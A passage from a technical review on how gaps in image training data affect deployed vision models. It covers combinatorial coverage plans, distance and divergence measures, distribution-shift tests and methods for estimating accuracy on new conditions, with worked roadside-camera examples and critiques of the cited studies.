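This analysis requires no images, because the source conditions come from the collection plan and the target conditions come from a list of sites, the time of day and weather archives. The result is also easy to act on, since adding rainy rural nights to the plan fills all three gaps.

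The importance of a gap in the dataset depends partly on how often that combination of conditions occurs in deployment, which image counts alone do not show. Developers should measure the frequency of each combination directly. Multiplying the share of hours that are at night by the share that are foggy, for example, would underestimate how often the two occur together wherever fog is more common at night.

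### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, tested whether such gaps match a real loss of accuracy. They used 32,000 colour satellite images, each 20 by 20 pixels, and trained a network to decide whether an image showed an aircraft. The only metadata was the general location, so they computed twelve more variables from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each variable's range into three equal bins and paired every bin with each label, as in "no aircraft, low average red", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs.

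| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs covered, out of 72 | 60 (83%) | 67 (93%) |
| Pairs absent from the other region | 1 of 60 (2%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |

A network trained on southern images was 98% accurate on southern images and 92.19% accurate on northern ones. A network trained on northern images had no such drop in accuracy on southern ones. The number of training images cannot explain this, because the southern set was about twice as large. But these are only two transfers, and some other difference between the regions could have produced the same pattern.

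The eight missing pairs cannot have caused most of the fall directly. Fewer than 100 northern images, less than 1% of the northern set, contained one, so errors on those images could account for at most 0.9 of the 5.8 percentage points. The network made most of its additional errors on images whose pairs it had seen in training. The missing pairs may therefore reflect a broader difference in colour between the regions.

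Ahamed and colleagues next looked for larger missing combinations, such as a label with four colour variables. They added every northern image that contained one to the southern training set and retrained the network. For comparison, they added the same number of randomly chosen northern images. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

| Combinations used to find gaps | Images added | Accuracy, chosen by gaps | Accuracy, chosen at random |
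|---|---|---|---|
| Label and two colour variables | 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| Label and three colour variables | 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| Label and four colour variables | 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

Adding 395 images chosen by gap-based selection gave higher accuracy than adding 879 random ones, but the two methods had different test sets. Each test set excluded the added images, so the gap-based test had no images with a missing combination of conditions, while the random test kept most of them. If those images are unusually hard, the gap-based test was easier.

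This could explain the whole difference at 879 images. Random selection would leave about 808 of the gap images among the 9,970 test images. If both networks had the same 2.92% error rate on all other images, an error rate of about 14% on the 808 gap images would lower the second network's accuracy to 96.15%. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest keeping some gap images for testing. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that gaps identify hard images than that training on those images improves a network's accuracy on other images.

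The study also needed images from the target, because the colour variables were computed from pixels. Ahamed and colleagues argue that ordinary metadata can often be used instead of image content. For example, time of day is related to brightness and shadow, and location matters too, because a July midnight looks very different in Greenland and Australia. Their dataset had too little metadata to test this.

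### How well gaps have predicted errors

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image with four variables: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map of visual similarity. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them.

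| Rotation | Accuracy | Target pairs missing from source | Source pairs missing from target | Accuracy, images with no missing pair | Accuracy, images with a missing pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

The missing pairs did identify harder images at these angles and at the three others tested. This split relied partly on the correct labels, though, because the digit was one of the variables. If a rotated 7 lands where there had been only upright 4s, it counts as a gap, and the network is likely to classify it as a 4.

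The share of target pairs missing from the source was almost useless for predicting overall accuracy. It stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of source pairs missing from the target rose steadily as accuracy fell, but it is risky to use with pilot images because a small sample will lack many of the source's pairs simply due to its size.

The result also depended on the choice of variables, because a count can detect a shift only if at least one variable changes with it. When Cody and colleagues left out the map region, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation hardly changes the amount of ink or the presence of a loop.

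When the researchers fine-tuned the network only on rotated digits with missing pairs, its accuracy did not improve either. Mixing 50 or 100 of these digits into a random sample led to lower accuracy than using the random sample alone. Adding images from the whole map region around a missing pair did help. For the roadside developers, this suggests photographing a range of wet and dark country scenes as well as the exact combination they lack.

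Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, report that the usefulness of coverage varies widely between datasets. They used six tables of measurements on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer, and no images. For each table, they calculated one coverage figure by comparing the training data with the test items a classifier got right, and another by comparing it with the items the classifier got wrong. They took a larger difference between the two figures to mean that coverage was better at anticipating errors.

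They tried to reduce the variation with *metric learning*, which transforms the data so that items with different labels lie farther apart. They tested two-way, three-way and four-way combinations on six datasets, for 18 comparisons in total. The best of three metric-learning methods improved the result in 10 comparisons, made no significant difference in five and made it worse in the three on the rice data. A developer could not do the same before deployment, because the researchers learned the transformation from all the labelled data, including the test items.

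The measure may also exaggerate how well coverage anticipates errors. It counts the training combinations that are absent from each group of test items, and a small group tends to lack more of them, whichever items it contains. An accurate classifier gets few items wrong, so its group of misclassified items is small. This would help explain why Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers.

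### Plans that cover every pair

Coverage is better justified as a way to plan a collection without gaps than as a way to forecast accuracy. A *pairwise* plan includes every possible pair of values from any two variables at least once. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) presents such a plan for a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. The scene is described by ten variables, including time of day, haze, street condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background.

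The ten variables allow 11,520 full combinations, or 9,216 after the researchers ruled out wet or icy streets without reflections. Those 9,216 contain only 321 different pairs of values, and a free program called PICT covered all of them with 21 scenes. So few scenes are enough because each one contains 45 pairs. At least 20 are needed, because street condition has five values and time of day has four, and each scene can show only one of the 20 resulting pairs.

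Gladisch and colleagues already had eight scenes covering 175 of the 321 pairs. PICT covered the rest with 15 more scenes. They also chose scenes at random to imitate driving without a plan. On average, 21 random scenes missed about 28 pairs, and 50 missed about three. Even 100 scenes sometimes missed one or two.

The savings grow with the number of variables. A model of roads and lanes with 15 variables had 1.8 trillion full combinations, but 420 scenes covered all 6,604 pairs of values. Adding road friction as a new variable with four values required 63 more scenes if all 420 had normal friction, but usually none if friction had varied at random among them. Varying factors that are not yet in the model can therefore save work later, as well as protect against spurious cues.

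Each of the 21 scenes is a type of image, and training may need hundreds of examples of each. Some types are much easier to find than others. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) rate how far a team recording street scenes can plan for different conditions. The team controls the vehicle and sensors, and it can find narrow junctions, cobbled streets and tram crossings on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain. It can use forecasts to plan for weather to some extent. Whether it records roadworks or particular behaviour by other road users depends mostly on luck. Kroth and colleagues recommend comparing the required conditions with those in existing recordings before each new round of driving.

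Pairwise plans can miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. In a hypothetical example using the earlier formula for how clearly an object stands out from camera noise, c√(Nm), a grey kitten has 5% contrast with the road and a white one has 20%. Each pixel collects 10,000 photons by day and 100 at night, and a kitten covers 100 pixels when near and 25 when far.

| Kitten | Light | Distance | Signal relative to noise |
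|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Night | Near | 5 |
| Grey | Day | Far | 25 |
| White | Night | Far | 10 |
| Grey | Night | Far | 2.5 |

The first three rows already contain every pair of conditions in the fourth, so a pairwise plan could leave out the hardest case. The evidence that pairs are usually enough comes from software, where a fault often depends on a few discrete settings, whereas in an image the effects of contrast, light and distance multiply. *TestifAI* (2026) makes the related criticism that combinatorial methods for deep learning are designed for diversity and coverage and do not predict how interacting conditions affect a model.

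Covering every three-way combination in the child-crossing example takes 73 scenes, and covering every four-way combination takes 210. *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using larger combinations only where safety depends on them. The process starts with the safety requirements, uses them to identify groups of images within the ODD that the data lack, and fills the gaps with synthetic images. The paper reports no experiments. In aviation, EASA's guidance anticipates coverage of pairs, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026).

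### Choosing variables, bins and exclusions

A long list of variables produces many missing combinations that have no effect on the model. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experiment for finding the variables that matter. The developer builds a test set that contains every combination. For each combination, the developer trains a new model with that combination left out of the training images, keeping the number of images the same, and checks whether the model does worse on test images that show it.

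*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports significance tests for the effects of five variables on three measures of performance on satellite images of aircraft. Image resolution, biome (such as desert or forest) and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected recall but not precision, and the angle of the satellite's view affected neither. The result for season is doubtful because its p-value was 0.038, and one result that low could easily occur by chance among 15 tests. The p-values for biome were all below 0.001. A developer could run a similar experiment on an existing dataset for a similar task, then include the variables that affected performance in the data collection plan.

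Continuous variables such as brightness or distance must be divided into bins. Wide bins can hide gaps. If "fog" covers everything from 50 metres of visibility to a kilometre, images from one misty morning are enough to count it as covered, even if none show dense fog. Narrow bins can create too many combinations to photograph, since doubling the number of bins for every variable quadruples the number of pairs.

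The number of cases grows quickly when a method requires full combinations of conditions. In an example from aircraft collision avoidance, which does not involve images, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided altitude difference, climb rate and time to closest approach into 100, 32 and 60 bins, giving 192,000 combinations. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* then uses the physics of flight to remove cases where the aircraft could not collide in the time left or were already moving apart, which leaves 76,416.

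Their 1.97 million simulated records covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. Coverage was 3.4% before the exclusions, and it fell because they removed more than two-thirds of the combinations in the data. The number of records was a very poor guide to coverage, and most of the variety was in harmless situations. The researchers' program also lists every missing combination, which is more useful for planning than the percentage. They stress that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a record in a bin does not show that the system behaves correctly there.

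Excluding impossible combinations saves effort, but people can be wrong about what is impossible. Lanus and Freeman use an example table of an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl, which covers 10 of 12 pairs of traits. One missing pair is having hair and not bearing live young. Many people would exclude it as impossible, but a platypus has both traits, and a deployed model could encounter one. Outdoor cameras can also record rain from a clear sky, which seems safe to exclude but occurs when wind carries rain from a nearby cloud. A developer should exclude a pair only for a physical reason, or after finding no instance of it in long records from the site.

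### Counting how often each combination appears

Combinatorial coverage treats one image of a rainy night the same as ten thousand. This suits software testing, where a single test can expose a fault that occurs every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that machine-learning models learn from repeated examples, so a single one may have no effect. They measured how often combinations appeared in the training data and how uneven frequencies affected the performance of several classical algorithms on one open dataset. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose, and standard measures of a variable's importance did not predict which. Adding more data did not always remove the effect.

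Those algorithms were not image networks, but the Waterbirds experiment described earlier supports the same point. Its training images include both kinds of bird on both backgrounds, so coverage of those pairs is 100%, yet the network did badly on its worst group. A simple improvement is to count a pair as covered only if it has at least, say, 100 images. Waterbirds on land, with 56 images, would then have counted as a gap. For weather, a minimum number of separate days makes more sense, and for backgrounds, a minimum number of sites.

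A developer who knows the deployment frequencies can compare them with the dataset's. In their paper on coverage-driven verification, Stefani and colleagues do this for one variable at a time with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

P(x) is the target share of value x and Q(x) is its share of the data. The result is zero if the shares match. The researchers suggest treating results below 0.05 as excellent and results of 0.5 or more as a failure, though these limits are their own, not EASA's.

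In the roadside example, deployment was 60% clear days, 25% clear nights and 15% snow, while the collected images were 90%, 10% and 0%. A share of zero would make D infinite, so Stefani and colleagues replace it with one in a million, which gives D ≈ 1.8. Replacing it with one in a thousand would give about 0.7. When a condition is missing, the size of D depends mostly on this arbitrary replacement value, so reporting that the condition is missing is clearer. D is more informative once the dataset has some images of the condition. If 1% of the images showed snow and 89% showed clear days, D would be about 0.4.

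Stefani and colleagues check combinations of variables in a second step. Moustafa and colleagues suggest also examining the images within each combination. A dataset may have many images of rainy nights but none with pedestrians, or the pedestrians in them may all wear similar clothes. Including the label as a variable, as in the California study, would reveal the missing pedestrians, but metadata rarely record visual variety such as differences in clothing.

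### Conditions nobody recorded

If each image has a time and a position, developers can recover some missing metadata by looking up the road type in OpenStreetMap and the weather in Open-Meteo, as Kroth and colleagues do. Map entries may be out of date, and Open-Meteo's historical weather comes from models, so it may not match the conditions in the image and could easily omit a shower over one street.

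Image labels can also substitute for detailed metadata. Gladisch and colleagues had no such metadata for Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German street scenes, so they noted which of 34 labelled classes appeared in each image. The 2,307 training images they analysed covered 89.8% of the possible combinations of presence and absence for pairs of classes. Many of the missing combinations were trivial, because the presence of a few classes, such as the recording car itself, never varied. The validation images, which developers use to choose a model's settings, contained no tunnels, so developers could not have used them to check how well a model handled tunnels.

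Other tools find gaps by analyzing the images themselves. DataEval's *Coverage* describes a check that flags any image with too few similar images in the dataset. In its example, a dataset has enough cows overall but only one or two on beaches, a gap that a typical metadata check would miss. Someone then has to look at the flagged images and work out what makes them unusual. The check can't detect a condition that is completely absent from the dataset, because there is no image to flag. To find such a condition, the developer has to compare the training images with images from a pilot that happens to include it.

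## Estimating the loss of accuracy from descriptions or a few images

A coverage count can show that a collection lacks rainy nights in the country, but not how many errors the gap will cause. The unknown in the error sum over conditions is R(c), the error rate in each condition the collection lacks. Some methods estimate the loss of accuracy from a written description of the deployment or from metadata, while others use unlabeled pilot images.

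### Predicting accuracy from a description

Models like CLIP compare images and text in a shared embedding space, so a caption can substitute for a photograph that hasn't been taken. *LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used this to predict how accurately 35 pretrained models would classify images in 23 datasets, given only the class names and a short description of each task.

The researchers first had GPT-3.5 write 50 captions for each class. Each model turned the captions into embeddings, and the researchers added random noise to imitate the variety of real photographs. They then counted how many captions were still closest to the right class name. Other scores measured how far apart the classes lay and whether synonyms such as "chair" and "seat" lay close together. A linear regression, fitted to other models and datasets with known accuracy, predicted accuracy from these scores.

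The best predictions were wrong by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points when assuming that a model would be as accurate as it is on ImageNet. The text scores were much less useful for choosing a model. On average, the five models with the highest ImageNet accuracy included 2.3 of the five most accurate models on a dataset, and adding the text scores barely changed that. All these figures are for models used without fine-tuning.

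Some differences between datasets are hard to put into words. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 have the same classes and nearly the same description, so a method that uses only text predicts the same accuracy for both. But a CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2.

Zohar and colleagues also tried to rank ImageNet and four of its variants by difficulty. They compared each dataset's description with a description of CLIP's training data, and this put six of the ten pairs in the right order, when guessing would get five on average. None of the other methods they tried did better, including several that used sample images. The test was small, and it was slightly unfair because two of the variants contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which makes them easier, and the descriptions did not mention this.

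The roadside developers could easily describe snow, but they would find it harder to describe how their camera renders it. LOVM has no test that isolates weather, so there is little reason to trust a text-based estimate of R(snow).

### Measuring distance in metadata

Ecologists often have field measurements from only a few places but maps of variables such as temperature and rainfall for everywhere. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed a way to mark the area where a model trained on those measurements should be about as accurate as it was in testing, which they call the *area of applicability*.

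The method starts by dividing each variable by its standard deviation in the training data and multiplying it by a weight for its importance to the model. It then calculates a *dissimilarity index* for each new place k:

DI = (distance from k to the nearest training point) / (average distance between training points)

Suppose the roadside developers describe each site by its snowy days per year and streetlights per kilometre, which have standard deviations of 5 and 10, and give snow twice the weight. A new site has 30 snowy days and 10 lights per kilometre, while the most similar training site has 15 and 20. The weighted differences are 2 × 15/5 = 6 for snow and 10/10 = 1 for lights, so the distance is √(6² + 1²) ≈ 6.1. If training sites are 2.8 apart on average, the index is 6.1/2.8 ≈ 2.2. The index would be 0 if the new site matched a training site exactly.

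To set a threshold, Meyer and Pebesma use cross-validation, which divides the training data into folds and tests the model on each fold after training it on the rest. They calculate the index of every training point relative to the nearest point in a different fold. A new place is outside the area of applicability if its index is above the 95th percentile of those values. According to *waywiser* (2023), the final version of the paper, published in 2021, instead sets the threshold at the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range.

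Meyer and Pebesma tested the method on 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, where they knew the true value at every location. Inside the area of applicability, the average error almost exactly matched the cross-validation error. They had chosen the 95th percentile because it gave this match, so the agreement is partly a result of that choice. The difference between errors inside and outside the area is more informative. In one example, with values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside and 0.38 outside.

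Those simulations suit the method because the mapped quantity depended only on the map layers, and most of the error came from a lack of similar training data. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error in harder tasks. They also warn that a high index means the error is unknown and may not be large.

The index is also harder to apply to a vision system because metadata only describe the circumstances of an image, whereas the map layers are the ecological model's inputs. Two sites can have the same snowfall and lighting even if one camera points at a white wall. The index is still an easy way to find unusual sites, and Meyer and Pebesma suggest that experts could set the weights before anyone has trained a model.

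The same distances can also make a held-out test more realistic. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) maps plant diversity in South America from clustered field surveys. Most of the continent is far from any survey site, and random cross-validation gave much better scores than a test that held out distant points. The package's algorithm tries many ways of grouping the data into folds and keeps the one whose nearest-neighbour distances best match those between the training data and the places where the model will be used. If the roadside system will be used in a distant region, its developers should hold out whole regions instead of random sites. Grouping cannot help if the new region is farther from the training sites than any two of those sites are from each other.

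### A bound on the target error

Once a developer has pilot images, it is possible to compare the images themselves. The best-known theory comes from the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published a first version in 2007. Write εₛ(h) and εₜ(h) for the error rates of a model h on the source and the target. A later form of their bound is

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + D + λ

Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model of the same kind can reach, and h\* is the model that reaches it. D is a distance between the two sets of images, defined as the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two models of that kind disagree.

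The proof starts from the fact that h can be wrong on a target image only if h\* is wrong or the two models disagree. They disagree at most D more often on the target than on the source. On a source image, they disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h\*) of the time. Adding the target error of h\*, D, and εₛ(h) + εₛ(h\*) gives the bound.

D requires no labels, and developers usually approximate it with a classifier. They mark every source image 0 and every pilot image 1, train a classifier to separate them, and measure its error rate e on held-out images, half from each set. The estimate is

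D ≈ 1 − 2e

If the classifier can only guess, e is 50% and the distance is 0. If it never makes a mistake, the distance is 1.

The bound is usually too loose to serve as a forecast. If a classifier separates the roadside training images from the pilot images 90% of the time, D is about 0.8 and the bound allows a target error of up to 84.6% plus λ, whereas the actual error in the earlier example was 10.9%. The bound is loose because the classifier can use any difference between the two sets, including traces of image resolution that don't affect vehicle recognition. In the pneumonia study, a network identified the hospital almost perfectly, so the bound would allow any error rate. The bound is tight only when the two sets are nearly impossible to separate and λ is small.

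λ also includes an error rate on the target, so nobody can measure it without target labels. If two clinics would label the same photograph differently, no single model can be right in both and λ is large, however similar their photographs are.

### How many images a test needs

A *two-sample test* addresses the narrower question of whether two sets of images could have come from the same distribution. The separating classifier can be used as one. On 100 held-out images, half from each set, it must classify at least 59 correctly for the result to be significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 images, the threshold is 527.

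DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes several alternatives. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which examines one feature at a time, such as brightness. For every brightness level, it compares the share of training images darker than that level with the share of pilot images darker than that level, and it takes the largest gap. When there are far more training images than pilot images, a gap above about 1.36/√n is significant, where n is the number of pilot images.

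Suppose 15% of the pilot images show snow and are brighter than every training image, while the rest are unchanged. The gap is then 0.15, and the developers need about 80 images for a roughly even chance of detecting it. If they test 512 features and correct for the number of tests, they need about 220, because the correction makes the threshold stricter.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares all the features together. It uses a score k that is high for similar images:

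MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the pilot − 2 × average k between them

If both sets come from the same distribution, images from different sets are on average as similar as images from the same set, and the score is close to zero. To judge whether a score is unusually large, a program pools the images, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the score each time. The difference is significant if fewer than 5% of these random divisions produce a score at least as large as the original.

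A small batch of images can be enough to detect a large shift. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for the weakest network and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the strongest. Using features from the weakest network, one test detected the shift in most batches of 16 images, while another had a low detection rate until the batches were larger. These rates cover only shifted batches, so they do not measure how often each test would raise a false alarm. Single images were much less informative, and the best of six methods for classifying them had an AUC of 0.77.

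The tests are particularly prone to false alarms on pilot images because they assume that the images are independent. Sixty-four photographs from one camera on one morning will differ from a training set that covers a whole year, even if that camera was in the training set. It is fairer to calculate the same score for single mornings in the training data and check whether the pilot's score is unusually high compared with theirs.

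Large samples cause the opposite problem, since a test with enough images will detect differences too small to matter. One of DataEval's detectors therefore calculates significance as if there were at most 75 images, so it reports a difference only when the average score moves by at least about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Describing the difference in words

A developer cannot learn what to photograph from a significant test result alone. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) introduced VisDiff, which uses captions and a language model to suggest what distinguishes two sets of images. Its comparison of ImageNet with ImageNetV2 pointed to a difference in the images' dates. All of ImageNet's images date from before 2012, while some of ImageNetV2's are from 2012 to 2014. The researchers conjecture that this contributes to the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2.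 The comparison required both sets of images to exist already, and it does not establish the cause of the drop.

Captioning every image is expensive, and a sample of captions can easily miss a rare difference. *LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings instead. It relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks each embedding into a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "surfboard". LatentDiff compares how strongly each feature responds in the two datasets and lists the features that differ most.

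The dictionary may have no entry for an unusual condition. As a backup, Flora and colleagues train a classifier, much like the one used to estimate D, to separate the two sets. They send only the images it scores as most typical of one set, usually fewer than ten, to a captioning model.

The test of the dictionary method, LatentDiff, used pairs of nearly identical datasets. For example, both sets contained ordinary pictures of dogs, but one also had a few dogs with surfboards and the other a few dogs with motorcycles. LatentDiff's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct words, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff's. VisDiff also tended to do worse as the distinguishing images became rarer, while LatentDiff hardly changed. It is unclear how often a developer would have understood the descriptions, because a similarity score is not a success rate.

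The test covers added objects, which are easy to name. Blur or an odd camera angle may be harder to name. A developer also has to judge which differences matter, since the same list could include both "more red cars" and "more snow".

### The operating-envelope proposal

Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, proposed a deployment rule based on the theoretical bound. A model's *operating envelope* is the set of environments whose distance from the training data is below a threshold d\*. A developer sets the threshold by splitting the training data into parts and measuring how far apart they are, and can refine it with data from later successful missions.

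They tried this on the aircraft images from Southern and Northern California. They used a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, modelled the distribution of those numbers, and estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between sets of images. The estimated divergences within the southern images had a mean of −11.8 and a spread of 3.77, while those from the southern images to the northern ones had a mean of −12.1 and a spread of 4.39.

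These distributions overlap almost completely. The means differ by 0.3, less than a tenth of either spread, so no threshold could separate the northern images from the southern ones. The negative values are a more basic problem, because KL divergence is never negative. The researchers may have calculated a related quantity, but then it is unclear what a larger or smaller value means.

They also report that misclassified images were farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. The values were −11.08 for missed planes and −8.70 for detected ones, and for images without aircraft, −10.10 for false alarms and −9.97 for correct answers. The misclassified images are farther away only if one ignores the minus signs, and the difference for images without aircraft is tiny.

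The experiment therefore only weakly supports the proposal. Comparing a new environment with the normal variation inside the training data is still sensible, especially if the training data is divided into whole sites. A developer would first have to check, on labelled data from several environments, that the model makes more errors in environments at a greater measured distance from the training data.

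### Predicting target accuracy from source accuracy

The theoretical bound suggests that target accuracy is predictable only when source and target are nearly alike. In practice it can be predictable even when it is much lower than source accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained thousands of models of many types and tested each on both a source and a target. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points often lay close to a straight line:

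Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where accuracies would otherwise bunch together. The table shows R², the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Source and target | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and a repeat collection, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
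| Earlier and later satellite images (FMoW) | 0.984 |
| Familiar and new wildlife cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Familiar and new wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 and the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

To use the line, a developer needs labelled target images and a few existing models. Suppose one model scores 90% on the source and 75% on the target, and another scores 95% and 82%. On probit-scaled axes, the line through those points has a slope of about 0.66. It predicts that a new model with 97% source accuracy would score about 86% on the target.

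Training on more images from the same collection, training for longer, and most design changes moved models along the line without changing it. For a developer planning a collection, this suggests that more images of the same conditions will help somewhat in deployment but will not close the gap. CLIP's effective robustness, discussed earlier, is its height above such a line.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. They model two classes of data as clouds of points and assume that the shift multiplies the distance between their centres by α and their spread by γ. If any other movement of the centres is in a random direction, the line for simple linear classifiers has a slope of α/γ. For example, if fog halved the distance between the centres and left the spread unchanged, the slope would be 0.5, and a model with 97.7% accuracy in clear air would score 84.1%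 in fog. Real image networks are far more complicated, so this example illustrates the theory but can't be used to calculate R(fog).

The line doesn't hold in some important cases. On the tumour images in Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Pretrained models can also follow a different line from models without pretraining, as they did on the wildlife camera images. For random noise, the fit improved from 0.44 to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as ordinary images. This agrees with their theory, but a developer can't easily check the equivalent property for a new hospital or a snowy road. The safest check is to test several models on labelled pilot images and see whether their accuracies fall on a line.

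### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own outputs on unlabelled images. One of them, average thresholded confidence (ATC), first sets a confidence threshold using the labelled test set. If the roadside model is wrong on 4.6% of test images, the developers choose a threshold, say 0.7, so that the model's confidence is below it on 4.6% of all test images. If the model's confidence is below 0.7 on 11% of the pilot images, they estimate an error rate of 11%.

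This estimate works only if confidence falls when errors rise. If the roadside network predicts "no vehicle" with high confidence in heavy snow, none of the snowy images will fall below the threshold, and the estimate will be about 4.9% instead of 10.9%. According to DataEval's documentation, tests that monitor a model's uncertainty ignore harmless changes in the images but also miss errors that the model makes confidently.

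Agreement between models can also help estimate accuracy. In a task with two labels, two networks that each make errors on 10% of images will disagree on 18% of images if their errors are independent, and on none if their errors are identical. Networks trained on the same collection tend to learn the same spurious cues, so they could all label a cow on sand as a camel, and disagreement would not reveal the error.

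Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Evaluate* that most such methods have to be adjusted for each new model. Their system, MetaEvaluator, learns how changes in the data relate to accuracy from the results of many earlier models, then adapts to a new model. In the image experiments, it trains on photographs that a generative model has edited to change the lighting, materials, camera, background or context (including weather and occlusion). The researchers report accurate estimates using far fewer resources than earlier approaches.

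The estimates are likely to be most accurate when the deployment conditions resemble those edits. The researchers also use CLIP to discard edited images that no longer seem to match their labels. This removes some mistakes, but it may also remove images where fog or an obstacle makes the object hard to recognise, which are the images a model is most likely to get wrong.

An estimate based on a wrong assumption can be worse than no estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using customer records from a music streaming service and a model that predicted which customers would leave. The researchers created three situations in which recorded activity fell, then compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The first applies the reweighting described earlier to old labelled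 records. The second, optimal transport, pairs new records with old ones and assumes that the labels stayed the same. The table shows the average size of each method's error.

| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A software fault recorded some activity as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

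Each method was accurate only when its assumption about the cause was right. The cause can also be ambiguous in camera images. A roadside camera might record more night images in which the road looks empty because traffic has fallen, or because people have started parking unlit cars there. Reweighting would suit the first case but not the second.

### What unlabelled images cannot show

No method can detect a change in p(y|x) from unlabelled images without an assumption about how p(y|x) changes. Such a method calculates its estimate from only the model and the images, so it must give the same estimate for two deployments with identical images but different correct labels, even though their error rates differ.

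If only one of two eye-screening programmes refers patients with moderate damage, and 10% of photographs show such damage, the error rate of a model that always refers these patients will be 10 percentage points higher in the programme that does not. Any estimate of the loss of accuracy based on the photographs alone will be wrong by at least 5 points in one of the two programmes, however many photographs it uses.

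Assumptions can make the problem solvable. Under pure label shift, for example, a developer can work out how common a disease is from the share of images that the model flags. If the model's sensitivity is a, its specificity is b and the flagged share is s, the share of diseased images is

π = (s − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

With the retinal system's overall sensitivity of 96.8% and specificity of 95.6%, flagging 9.9% of images implies that about 6% of the images show disease. If a new camera has increased the number of false alarms, the formula will count the extra ones as additional disease.

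A shift that a test detects may be harmless. If a model has the same error rate R(c) in every condition, changing how often those conditions occur does not change its overall error rate. When error rates differ, a shift towards conditions where the model makes fewer errors lowers the overall rate. Leest and colleagues note that engineers often monitor changes in a model's inputs as a warning of lower performance, although the two are only weakly correlated. A positive test is a good reason to label some of the pilot images, but does not by itself show that the model needs more training data.

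Labelling a few images often gives a better estimate than any of these methods. Zohar and colleagues recommend testing directly when data from the task are available. With 100 independent labelled images and a true error rate of 10.9%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, less than half the average error of their text-based predictions.

The developer needs more images to estimate R for a single condition. If 15 of the 100 images show snow, the margin of error for R(snow) is about 25 points, and reducing it to 10 takes around 90 snowy images. Developers who start in summer have to wait for those images, borrow them from another dataset or create them artificially.

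## Testing on simulated and generated images

The roadside developers have a network and a set of clear images, but no snowy ones. If they can make snowy versions of some of the clear images, they can run the network on both versions and see how much the error rate rises. This gives them an estimate of R(snow).

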